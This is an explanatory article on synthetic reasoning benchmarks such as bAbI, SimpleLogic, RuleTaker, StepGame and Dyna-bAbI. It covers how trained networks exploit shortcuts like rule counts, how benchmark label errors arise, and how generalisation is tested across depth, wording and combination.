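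Irrelevant material that resembles the question doesn't always lower accuracy. *Llama See, Llama Do (2025)* tested Llama-3.1-8B on completing statements such as "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Given only the statement, the model favoured continuations like "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, it moved towards "Spanish". Unrelated sentences and random words slightly lowered the score that the model gave to the right answer. A related sentence can show what sort of answer is expected, much as the extra facts in CLUTRR may have helped the text networks. It lowers accuracy when it contains a competing answer or a number that the model could use in the calculation.

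*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems (2026)* tests reasoning models on problems made of clauses, which are logical conditions on a set of variables. The models did significantly worse with 100 clauses than with 50, and about equally badly whether the second 50 were new or a copy of the first 50 with the variables renamed. A solver that detected the repetition could reuse its work, but the models rarely detected it. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the amount of material, whether or not it contains anything new. Shuffling the clauses lowered accuracy further in most settings, but since every clause moved, this doesn't show where a distractor does the most harm.

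BABILong, a benchmark published in 2024, uses much longer texts, made by scattering the sentences of bAbI stories through passages from books. The question and the supporting facts stay the same while the surrounding text grows. The language models of 2024 lost accuracy well before the text reached the maximum length they could accept. Longer texts also put the facts further apart and further from the question, so the drop combines the effects of length and position. Book passages are also easier to tell apart from the supporting facts than the other sentences in an ordinary bAbI story are, so they are a weaker test of whether a model can ignore irrelevant text that resembles the facts.

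## How networks score well without the intended reasoning

A network can answer correctly without using the supporting facts. Saparov and He added a distractor to PrOntoQA because a model could otherwise score almost perfectly by finding one sentence and checking it for the word "not". A pattern that predicts the label without the intended reasoning is called a shortcut. One way to look for shortcuts is to remove part of every problem and measure how far the score falls.

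### Answering without the question, or without the story

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this with bAbI and four other reading tests. In one version, they paired each story and its answer with a randomly chosen question, so only the story could help. In another, they kept each question with its answer and swapped in a random story. They then trained a memory network on each version and on the intact problems. The table gives results for nine of the twenty bAbI tasks.

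| Accuracy (%) | Story and question | Story only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 100 | 53 | 18 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 100 | 86 | 17 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 39 | 60 | 22 |
| 5: three-argument relations | 99 | 31 | 34 |
| 6: yes/no questions | 100 | 48 | 50 |
| 7: counting | 94 | 85 | 48 |
| 13: "they" for two people | 94 | 94 | 18 |
| 18: size reasoning | 93 | 53 | 91 |
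| 20: motives | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Given only the story, without the question, the network answered at least half the questions correctly on 14 of the 20 tasks. Two of the 14 are yes/no tasks, where guessing scores about 50%, but the other 12 have more possible answers.

The way the generator picks its questions explains much of this. A blind guess on task 1 is right only 17% of the time. Each task 1 story has ten sentences, and the generator asks a question after every second one. After two sentences, the story has usually placed two people, so naming either one's room is right at least half the time. Later there are up to four people to ask about, though some share a room. If the generator picks people, rooms and questions at random, a reader who always names the room with the most people in it would be right 69% of the time after two sentences and 46% after ten, averaging 53% over the five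 questions. The network may have used some other method, but it could score 53% without knowing the question.

Other tasks are more predictable. In the football story from task 2, the football is the only object, so a reader could guess the question. In task 13, two people move together, so their room is the answer whichever of them the question is about. On task 3, the network did better without the question (60%) than with it (39%). The question can only add information, so the 39% is due to poor training as well as the difficulty of the task.

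Size reasoning has the opposite pattern, with scores of 91% from the question alone and 93% from the story and question together. The objects probably keep the same relative sizes from story to story, so a network can memorise which ones fit inside which. This would also explain the simple recurrent network's 91% on this task in the football blog post.

On tasks 5 and 6, however, neither the passage nor the question alone helped the network much. Kaushik and Lipton got a similar result on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A different network answered 71% of the questions exactly when given both parts, 11% with only the passage and 1% with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a reading test report the passage-only and question-only scores.

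A later benchmark shows that the result of this check depends on which model is tested. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains short arguments generated from everyday sentences, each with a statement to be judged true, false or uncertain. Given the statements without the arguments, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33.7%, almost exactly chance, compared with 40.0% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. On CLUTRR and ProofWriter, it was also within four points of chance. But a simple word-based classifier that Chen and colleagues trained and tested on JustLogic's statements alone scored 63.2%.

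GPT-4 had only a few examples to learn from, so its score mainly shows whether general knowledge helps. The classifier had thousands, enough to learn the generator's phrasing. The generator almost always wraps a true or false statement in a phrase such as "The claim that ... holds true", but it usually leaves an uncertain one as a plain sentence. Also, only true and false statements appear in the argument. A hand-written rule that uses both clues and does no reasoning scores 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten language models Chen and colleagues tested.

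They then re-scored every model on the problems that the rule gets wrong. Meta's Llama3-70B fell from 65% to 49%, but OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5 fell only from 89% to 83%. The 18 human participants scored 78% on these problems and 73% overall, so the problems don't seem to be inherently harder. The clues had inflated mainly the weaker models' scores.

### SimpleLogic: one set of problems, sampled in two ways

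Removing half of a problem can't reveal a clue that depends on both halves. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues instead trained a network on problems sampled in one way and tested it on problems sampled from the same space in another way.

SimpleLogic is a simpler problem space than DeepLogic or RuleTaker. Its problems have no variables or negation, and each uses 5 to 30 predicates, all adjectives that may apply to one person, Alice. A typical rule is "If smart and cautious, sad." Each rule has one to three conditions, and each problem has at least one fact and at most four times as many rules as predicates. The task is to decide whether Alice has a certain property, and the reasoning depth is at most six.

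#### A hand-built network that solves every problem

Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, which processes text in a stack of layers, could represent the right procedure for solving SimpleLogic problems. In the proof, they set the weights by hand so that a BERT with *n* layers carries out forward chaining and solves every problem that takes up to *n* − 2 steps.

The first layer turns each rule into a vector that holds three conditions and a conclusion. Each of these has a code for its name and a number for whether it has been proved. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the gaps. In each later layer, every condition looks for a statement whose conclusion has the same name and copies its truth value. The copy is slightly blurred, and comes out between 0.8 and 1 for a proved statement and between 0 and 0.2 for an unproved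 one. The layer adds up the rule's three values to get *s* and computes

10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)]

If all three conditions hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the rule's conclusion counts as proved. If any condition fails, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer therefore completes one round of forward chaining, and the last layer also outputs the answer to the query.

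Zhang and colleagues built this network with the standard twelve layers, and it solved every problem up to depth ten, so if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, the cause isn't that the network is too small.

#### Rule-first and label-first sampling

If problems were drawn uniformly from the whole space, over 99.99% of them would have the maximum 30 predicates and 120 rules, because there are far more ways to choose 120 rules than ten. Zhang and colleagues instead used two methods that can each produce any problem in the space.

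Rule-first sampling resembles RuleTaker's method. The program randomly picks how many predicates, facts and rules to use, fills in the facts and rules, chooses a query and computes the label by forward chaining.

Label-first sampling sets the answers before generating the rules. The program arranges the predicates in layers and marks each one true or false at random. The true predicates in the first layer become the facts. Each predicate in a later layer gets a rule whose conditions are predicates from the previous layer with the same mark, so a true predicate has a proof and a false one has a rule that fails. The program then adds random rules as distractors, but skips any rule that would derive a false predicate from true ones.

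Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 for each depth from zero to six. The last row of the table shows test results on a slightly altered version of label-first sampling that gives true predicates more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
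| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each network was nearly perfect on problems generated by the same method as its training problems. At depth six, the accuracy of the network trained on rule-first problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3% on label-first problems, not far above guessing. Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this, since a small change to one of the methods brought accuracy back down to 55%.

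Forward chaining works equally well however a problem was generated, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. Their evidence is strongest for the deeper problems. Up to depth two, the rule-first network scored over 99% on both kinds of problem, as a correct procedure for shallow problems would. But the label-first network failed on rule-first problems of depth one, and beyond depth two it did better as the problems got deeper, which would be strange for a network that followed proofs step by step.

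### A clue in the number of rules

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to something very simple, the number of rules in a problem. A small case shows why this predicts the answer. Suppose there are three predicates, `a`, `b` and `c`, and the only fact is `a`. The query is `c`, and every rule has one condition. There are six possible rules:

```
b :- a.    c :- a.    a :- b.
c :- b.    a :- c.    b :- c.
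```

`c` is provable if the program contains `c :- a`, or both `b :- a` and `c :- b`. With a single rule, only `c :- a` works, so `c` is provable in 1 of 6 programs. With two different rules, `c` is provable in 6 of 15 programs. Five of these contain `c :- a`, and the sixth consists of `b :- a` and `c :- b`. With three different rules, `c` is provable in 13 of 20 programs. Ten of these contain `c :- a`, and the other three contain `b :- a` and `c :- b` but not `c :- a`.

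| Number of rules | Possible programs | Programs that prove `c` | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If a test has equal numbers of problems with one, two and three rules, always answering "false" scores 59%. Answering "true" when there are three rules and "false" otherwise scores 69%, without using the content of the rules.

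Problems with more rules are more likely to have the label "true", because adding a rule to a program without negation can create a proof but never destroy one. Almost any natural way of sampling will therefore produce this correlation. In Zhang and colleagues' rule-first data, most problems with more than 40 rules have the label "true", and at 80 rules the share is 93%. They found the same tendency in label-first and uniform sampling, but its strength varied, so a network that learns to rely on rule counts from one method will make mistakes on data from another.

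#### Hiding the count with noise rules

A generator could try to hide the count by padding every problem to the same length with noise rules. Here is a one-rule problem padded to three rules:

```
a.
c :- a.
q :- r.    % noise
s :- t.    % noise

? c.  1
```

Every padded problem now has three rules, so a network can't use the total to predict the label. But the noise rules must use fresh predicates to guarantee that they don't change the label, which makes them easy to exclude from the count. Each of the six possible real rules mentions `a` or `c`, and a network can read both names from the fact and the query. By counting only the rules that mention at least one of them, it recovers the original count and the 69% score.

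Padding with rules about the problem's own predicates would hide this count too. Three of the six rules can never help to prove `c`. Two of them, `a :- b` and `a :- c`, only derive `a`, which is already a fact, and the third, `b :- c`, needs `c` to be true already. A generator could add these until every problem had three rules about `a`, `b` and `c`, without changing any label. A network could still answer "true" if any rule has `c` as its conclusion and "false" otherwise, which scores 83% on the same mix of problems, more than counting the rules. Looking for such a rule is the first step of backward chaining, so it is partly legitimate reasoning, but the network never checks whether the rule's condition holds.

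Measurements on real data are consistent with this. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured how strongly various features of rule-first problems correlate with the label. The correlation was 0.28 for the number of rules and 0.43 for the number of times the query's predicate occurs, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

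DeepLogic and RuleTaker avoid the simplest form of this clue because they pair each program with several queries, half of them true. Any count over the whole program is then the same for the true and false queries, so a clue has to involve the query as well. DeepLogic's false queries often match the same rule as the true one, as `kd(a,tz)` and `kd(h,q)` did in the two-step example.

### What balancing achieved, and what it costs

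Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT was really using the rule count by removing the clue from the training data. They sampled about 5.6 million rule-first problems, ten times as many as they needed. They then discarded problems until the labels "true" and "false" were equally common at each rule count up to 80, while keeping each count as frequent as before. These are the results at depth six:

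| Accuracy (%) | Rule-first test | Balanced rule-first test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Trained on balanced rule-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original network lost seven points when rule counts no longer helped, so it had been using them. Training on balanced data, which removed this clue, raised accuracy on label-first problems by about eleven points, to 68%. The hand-built network scores 100%, so other clues evidently remained.

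Removing more clues quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some feature have the same label. A balanced set of *N* such problems needs *N*/2 with the rarer label, and only a share 1 − *p* of the samples have it, so the generator has to produce

*N* / (2(1 − *p*))

problems. Combining features makes *p* larger. Zhang and colleagues worked through one case, using the number of facts, the number of rules and the average number of predicates per statement. The last of these matters because a rule with more conditions is harder to satisfy.

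| Problems with | Share labelled "true" | Samples needed per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, 2.65 to 2.75 predicates per statement | 97.5% | 20 |
| 15 facts, 2.65 to 2.75 predicates per statement, 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 |

These figures are for a single combination of values, and other combinations can be more lopsided. Balancing the rule count alone, for up to 110 rules, would have required over 100 times as many samples and about 200 hours on a 40-core processor. Zhang and colleagues also argue that no one can list every such feature, since any two can be combined into a third. They conclude that removing them all isn't feasible.

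Vompa and Tammet found a more efficient method, which edits problems instead of discarding them. To turn a provable problem into an unprovable one, their program removes rules or facts until the proof fails, then adds rules that reach the same conclusions from conditions that are harder to prove. To make an unprovable problem provable, it adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. The original and edited problems look almost the same but have opposite labels. Adding these pairs to the training data reduced the label's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of times the query's predicate occurs from 0.43 to 0.08.

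How much the pairs improved accuracy depended on the rest of the training. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer networks on rule-first problems and tested them on label-first ones. On problems of the same size and depth as in training, the pairs added about seven points when the network also learned to write out derivations, but made no measurable difference when it learned only to give answers. Learning from derivations raised accuracy more, by about 19 points on average. With enough layers, networks that answered directly came close to those that wrote out their steps, except on problems deeper than any in training. So Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't show that such networks can't learn the logic, though clean data alone wasn't enough for them to learn it.

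#### Why training favours the clue

Training can fail to find the right procedure even when it is available to a network. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give one explanation for a closely related problem in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Rules with one condition can be drawn as arrows between predicates, and `c` follows from `a` if a path of arrows leads from `a` to `c`. Ye and colleagues study the version without directions, where a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and later language models) has to decide which points in a diagram are connected by a path of lines.

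Two-layer transformers trained on random diagrams with 20 points solved almost all new random diagrams, but almost none made of two separate chains of ten points. A diagram counted as solved only if the network was right about whether each pair of points was connected. In a random diagram, two points that each have many lines are probably connected, so counting lines works well. In a pair of chains, counting lines does little to show whether two points belong to the same chain.

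For a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues proved that *L* layers can handle paths of at most 3^*L* steps, or nine steps for two layers. They also proved that training diagrams with longer paths strengthen the line-counting shortcut, because the network has no better way to reduce its errors on them. Diagrams within the limit weaken the shortcut and strengthen the exact method. Both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method when trained only on diagrams within the limit.

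This can't fully explain the SimpleLogic result, because BERT has enough layers for ten steps and the training problems needed at most six. But it does show that the difficulty of the training problems can determine whether a network learns the method or the clue, even when it could learn either.

### When the stored answer is wrong

A network can also gain points by learning a benchmark's mistakes. If the generator makes the same kind of error in the training and the test data, a network that copies the error will outscore one that reasons correctly.

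This seems to have happened with StepGame, a 2022 benchmark that extends bAbI's positional reasoning task to chains of up to ten spatial relations. It has a clean version and a noisy one with irrelevant statements. Yang and colleagues ran their combination of a language model and a logic program on 1,000 of the noisy test problems. Its answer differed from the label on 108, and in 107 of these the label was wrong. For example, one story places J to the right of Y, and the question is where Y is in relation to J. The label is "right", but the correct answer is "left".

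About 11% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect reasoner would score only about 89%. Yet SynSup, a trained network, scored 92% to 99% on problems with one to three steps, while Yang and colleagues' system scored 89% to 93%. Yang and colleagues attribute SynSup's higher scores to its having learned the errors in its training data.

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the errors to the sentence templates. StepGame's program chooses a relation, computes the label from it, and then picks one of 214 sentence templates supplied by crowdworkers. Fourteen of the templates are wrong. For example, some templates for "the first object is to the right of the second" put the second object on the right. The table shows the number of test problems with at least one faulty sentence.

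| Problems with a faulty sentence (%) | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version | 8 | 15 | 33 | 54 |
| Noisy version | 20 | 30 | 57 | 74 |

Longer problems have more chances to include a faulty sentence. If each sentence has a 7.64% chance of being faulty, as in the clean one-step problems, the chance that at least one of ten sentences is faulty is 1 − (1 − 0.0764)^10, or about 55%, close to the observed 54%. The share of problems with a faulty sentence is much higher than the share of wrong answers because a faulty sentence can describe a distractor, or its effect can be too small to change the overall direction. After repairing or removing the bad templates, Li, Hogg and Cohn matched each sentence to its template, passed the relations to a logic program, and made no errors.

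Yang and colleagues also generated 400 problems with a later version of CLUTRR's program and found 16 with data errors. In nine, the program put the wrong name into a noise sentence. In one of these, Bruno is labelled as Maryann's uncle, but the noise sentence has Maryann telling "her son Bruno" to bathe the dog. Five others came from inconsistent families, one had a wrong label, and one had an ambiguous sentence. Taking the noise facts from the same family as the answer doesn't prevent mistakes in the family or the wording.

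The original CLUTRR data appears to be much worse than the later version. Yang and colleagues' system scored 68.5% on the original's clean stories and 97% on the later version, a gap they attribute mostly to errors in the stories and families. The graph network in Sinha and colleagues' comparison was not given any badly worded sentences, so some of its lead over the text networks may be due to the wording.

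Errors can also come from the solver. *ProofWriter* (2020) reports that a bug in RuleTaker's check for stratified programs let through a few theories with several valid readings, so a fact could be true or false depending on which reading the solver chose. Other theories had rules such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which a solver can't evaluate without a list of everyone the theory covers. ProofWriter's designers regenerated the theories without these faults.

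Checks of newer benchmarks have found fewer errors. Chen and colleagues tested all 7,000 JustLogic problems against complete truth tables, and 6,972 labels agreed. *SATBench* (2025) uses a language model to turn logical formulas into puzzles, and a manual check of 100 examples found that 97% of the translations were accurate. In one faulty translation, the formula gave a Dr. Brown project 1 whenever he had project 0, but the puzzle gave it to him whenever he did *not*.

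Hand-written problems can have more errors than most of these. FOLIO gives each problem in both English and logical notation. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) ran a solver on the notation, and the results contradicted 18% of the labels. Most of these mismatches came from mistakes in the notation, but the auditors still had to change 8.4% of the labels after correcting it.

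## Testing on problems unlike the training data

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT relied on clues by testing it on problems from a second sampling method, but the two methods differed in several ways. A generator's designers can also run more controlled tests by changing one property of the problems and keeping the others as they were in training. The solver still provides correct labels, and if accuracy falls, the changed property is the likely cause.

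Suppose a network has trained on problems like this one: "The lion likes the cow. If someone likes the cow then they are cold. Is the lion cold?" The table shows five ways to make the test problems differ from the training problems.

| Property | Changed problem |
|---|---|
| Depth | Add "If someone is cold then they are nice" and ask whether the lion is nice. |
| Symbols | "The wug likes the dax. If someone likes the dax then they are blick. Is the wug blick?" |
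| Wording | "The lion has a soft spot for the cow. Anyone fond of the cow tends to feel chilly." |
| Combination | After separate training on rules with "not" and rules with two conditions: "If someone likes the cow and is not big then they are cold." |
| Difficulty | Rules that no chain of forced steps can settle, so a solver has to try out possibilities |

In practice one change often brings another with it. A longer proof, for example, usually needs a longer text.

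### Depth

Cingillioglu and Russo trained their networks on chains of up to three rules and tested them on chains of up to 32. They ran each network for one round more than the number of steps, so it had enough rounds to finish. Every version of the network became steadily less accurate as the chains grew. Cingillioglu and Russo suspect that each round slightly blurs the state vector, until it no longer holds the information the network needs.

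A steady fall in accuracy as proofs get longer suggests a roughly correct procedure that makes small errors. If a network got each step right 98% of the time and guessed the answer after any mistake, it would score 97% on three-step proofs and 76% on 32-step proofs. A network that had only memorised patterns of up to three steps would drop to about 50% at four steps. The test doesn't completely isolate depth, because a 32-step proof uses 33 lines of the program and a three-step proof only four, so the network also has more rules to choose from.

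Clark and colleagues avoided this problem with RuleTaker by asking questions of different depths about the same theories. They trained separate versions of RoBERTa, each on questions up to a given depth, and tested every version on questions up to depth five.

| Accuracy (%) by depth of question | All | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on depth 0 | 53.5 | 100 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
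| Trained up to depth 1 | 63.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Trained up to depth 2 | 83.9 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| Trained up to depth 3 | 98.9 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

Some of these scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. The version trained on depth zero was given only questions that could be answered by finding a statement in the text, so it learned to treat every missing statement as false. If a three-step proof shows that the lion is green, this version wrongly answers "false" to "The lion is green" and "true" to "The lion is not green". Most deep questions are about facts that follow from the theory, so it gets nearly all of them wrong. Its overall score of 53.5% is close to chance only because it averages perfect scores on one kind of question with very low scores on another.

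Training up to depth three was enough for questions two steps deeper. This is fairly good evidence of a learned procedure that extends beyond the training depths, though five steps is not far beyond three. The result also depends on the network. After the same training, BERT scored 95% on the whole test, while ESIM, a network based on LSTMs, scored 80%.

*Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* reports a similar jump between training depths two and three. RoBERTa scored 56% on depth-three questions after training up to depth two, and 90% after training up to depth three. Problems can also be out-of-distribution because they are easier than the training data. The paper tests this on ConceptRules V2, another generated set of rule problems in English. After training only on three-step problems, RoBERTa scored 98% on three-step problems but 83% on one-step problems, while the adapted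 DeepLogic network scored at least 98% on both.

In CLUTRR, depth is the number of family facts that a network has to combine. Sinha and colleagues trained networks on stories with two or three facts, or with two to four, and tested them on stories with up to ten. Every network did worse as depth increased. Training on the wider range improved every network's results, and the graph network's improved the most.

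A ten-fact story requires deeper reasoning than a three-fact one, but it also mentions more people, and the generator assembles it from at least four separately written texts. Crowdworkers with limited time also did worse on longer stories, scoring above 70% on those with up to three facts but 40% to 50% on longer ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example. A network could therefore know all the kinship rules and still score badly on long stories.

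### Symbols

Cingillioglu and Russo's networks handled 64-character names on the one-step task, but this is easier than it sounds, because two random names share their first three letters only once in 17,576 cases.

Cingillioglu and Russo also gave the network the names `p`, `pp`, `ppp` and so on up to 64 letters, and plotted the vectors it used to represent them. As the names got longer, the vectors converged on two points, one for odd lengths and one for even lengths, so the network could hardly distinguish 60 `p`s from 62. The 64-character result therefore shows only that the network can compare unfamiliar names that differ in many places. A harder test would use long names that differ by a single letter.

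### Wording

Clark and colleagues tested their RuleTaker networks on two sets of rules that people had written independently of the generator. One was a classic logic puzzle about birds, in which birds fly unless they are "abnormal" and ostriches are abnormal. Every network trained on questions needing at least one reasoning step got at least 39 of the 40 questions right. The vocabulary was new to the networks, so they were not relying on particular words.

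The other set described electrical circuits. One rule, for example, makes a circuit complete if it has a switch that is on. On the largest version, with twelve rules, deeper training made the results worse:

| Trained up to depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) on twelve-rule circuits | 91.9 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 86.0 | 76.7 |

The cause was the rare type of false question already mentioned, which the training data had hardly prepared the networks for. In the first column, a network that can't apply even one rule scored 92%, presumably because answering "false" to anything not stated in the text is usually right on this test. A high score here is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

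For a larger test, Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite the generator's sentences in their own words. "Alan is blue. Alan is rough. Alan is young." became "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." They assembled 40,000 questions from the rewritten sentences. The table compares a network trained only on the generator's sentences, at depths up to five, with one also trained on rewritten sentences. Neither network had trained on any of the rewritten sentences in the test.

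| Accuracy (%) by depth of question | All | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on generated sentences | 66.6 | 85.8 | 73.6 | 48.6 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Also trained on rewritten sentences | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

Depth-zero questions need no rules, so the first network's errors there are probably reading errors. Deeper questions give it more sentences to misread, and a single misreading can break the proof. Training on freer wording removed most of the errors, so the low scores on deep questions are weak evidence about how well it reasons.

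DeepLogic's network had more trouble with rewritten sentences. *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* trained an adapted version of the network on problems of all depths, including some rewritten ones. This version scored 88% on a test with the generator's sentences and 74% when the test also included rewritten sentences. RoBERTa scored 97% and 95%, probably helped by its pre-training on ordinary English.

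In another of the paper's experiments, RoBERTa and the adapted network were trained on the simplified version of ConceptRules V1, where the rules always come in a regular order, and tested on the full version, where the order is random. RoBERTa scored 50% and the adapted network 75%. The paper concludes that RoBERTa relies too much on the order of the rules. But the full version also has 24 relations instead of 7 and about ten times as many named things, so the order may not be the only cause. The adapted network's training also reshuffled the rules for every batch of problems, which would have given it an advantage if RoBERTa's training did not.

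Sinha and colleagues separated the effects of wording and logic more clearly. In their main experiments, the test stories used crowdworkers' texts that had not appeared in training. When they used the same texts in training and testing, the text networks performed nearly as well as the graph network, even on new combinations of family relations. Most of the text networks' disadvantage therefore came from reading unfamiliar sentences.

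### Combination

Compositional generalisation means solving new combinations of elements that were seen separately in training. The original bAbI tasks don't test it, because each test set contains the same elements as its training set. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, rewrote the bAbI generator so that users can choose the elements of a task in a settings file. They sort the elements into three groups:

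| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Events | moving, grabbing, dropping, giving |
| Linguistic forms | pronouns, joint subjects ("Jeff and Fred"), negation ("Julie is not in the park"), alternatives ("John is either in the park or the school") |
| Questions | where someone or something is, where it was before, yes/no, how many, what someone is carrying, who gave what to whom |

Task 2 of bAbI involves moving, grabbing and dropping, with questions about where objects are. Task 11 involves moving and pronouns, with questions about where people are. A network that has learned both tasks should be able to solve this problem, which belongs to neither: "John picked up the milk. Following that he went to the garden. Where is the milk?"

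Tamari and colleagues trained networks on the original data for two, seven or twelve tasks, then tested them on stories that mix all the elements of those tasks. Every element appears in training, but many combinations don't. For instance, the training stories use pronouns only with movements, and those in which someone gives something away never include questions about where an object was before.

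The table compares five networks. The Recurrent Entity Network and STM were designed with tasks like bAbI's in mind, and STM held the best bAbI result at the time. BiDAF is a general question-answering network. RoBERTa and T5, a Google model, are both pre-trained on ordinary text.

| Accuracy (%) | Entity Network | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven original tasks | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
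| Two-task mixture | 72 | 68 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Seven-task mixture | 22 | 27 | 31 | 58 | 63 |
| Twelve-task mixture | 32 | 36 | not tested | not tested | 67 |

All five models were nearly perfect on the original tasks, but their scores differed on the mixtures. The specialised bAbI networks did worst, and pre-training helped far more than a design meant for this kind of reasoning. The best of the other pre-trained models, a large version of ALBERT, reached 80% on the seven-task mixture.

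Some of the errors come from a gap in the training data. When Jeff hands Daniel the milk, a reader can infer that they are in the same place, but the original bAbI tasks never ask where people are after a gift. T5 correctly answered only 12% of the two-fact questions that depended on a gift, compared with 72% of all two-fact questions. Its training data showed how giving changes who has an object, but no training question depended on what giving implies about location, so the errors are partly due to missing information and not just a failure to combine what it had learned.

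Tamari and colleagues tried two ways of improving the training data for T5. The first kept the original stories and added every possible question about where people and objects are. The second generated new, more varied stories, chosen so that questions needing one, two, three or more supporting facts were about equally common, since most random questions need only one or two. The new stories still left out some combinations, such as pronouns with grabbing or giving.

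| T5's training data | Seven tasks: questions | Accuracy on mixture (%) | Twelve tasks: questions | Accuracy on mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63,000 | 63 | 108,000 | 67 |
| Original plus location questions | 190,000 | 72 | 369,000 | 72 |
| Varied stories | 17,000 | 96 | 25,000 | 85 |

Variety helped much more than quantity. The varied stories gave the best results with less than a tenth of the questions in the enlarged original data. Adding 500 mixed examples per question type to the original training data also brought T5 above 90% on both mixtures. So the network could learn the combinations, but had not learned them from the original data.

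Even after training on varied stories, T5 did not answer consistently about the same facts. Tamari and colleagues took 446 yes/no questions with the answer "yes", such as "Is Bill in the bathroom?", and rephrased each as "Where is Bill?". T5 got 79% right in the "where" form but only 48% in the yes/no form. In one story, it placed Bill in the bathroom when asked where he was, but answered "maybe" when asked whether he was there. An earlier sentence in the story said Bill was "either in the hallway or the office", and in the training data such sentences usually came with the answer "maybe".

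One of the failures was mainly due to story length. For questions that need three or more facts, T5 trained on varied stories scored 94% on the seven-task mixture but 78% on the original bAbI tasks, which should be easier. The varied stories have about 20 sentences, while stories in bAbI task 3 average 52. Without the breakdown by task and length, readers could mistake the lower score for a failure to combine facts.

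### Difficulty

A deep problem isn't necessarily a difficult one. In a chain of five rules, each conclusion leads directly to the next, and a solver never has to guess. Guessing is necessary in this set of rules, which describes the ingredients of a recipe:

- If no carrots then apples.
- If carrots then apples.
- If apples then carrots.
- If carrots then no apples.

With no fact to start from, a solver has to assume something. If the recipe has carrots, the second rule requires apples and the fourth forbids them. If it has no carrots, the first rule requires apples, and the third then requires carrots. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so no recipe follows all four rules. Deciding whether a set of conditions like this can be met is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT. No known method solves every large SAT problem quickly.

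Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, argue that random sampling mostly misses the hard problems. They start from random clauses, conditions on three variables each, such as "carrots or apples or no steak". With ten possible ingredients there are 2^10 = 1,024 recipes, and each clause rules out one-eighth of them. With *m* random clauses, the average number of recipes left is

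1,024 × (7/8)^*m*

| Clauses | Average number of recipes left | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71 | almost always "satisfiable" |
| 50 | 1.3 | depends on the particular clauses |
| 80 | 0.02 | almost always "unsatisfiable" |

If a generator picks the number of clauses from a wide range, that number alone predicts most of the labels, much as the number of rules did in SimpleLogic. The hard problems lie in the narrow range where about half of random problems are satisfiable, which is also where solvers have the most work to do. Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their problems from this range and turned each clause into an English rule.

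To measure difficulty, they ran a standard solver, Z3, and counted its guesses and the dead ends that made it backtrack. For RuleTaker, both medians were zero. For their own rules with 5 to 12 variables, both medians were four. These problems are still very easy by the standards of SAT research.

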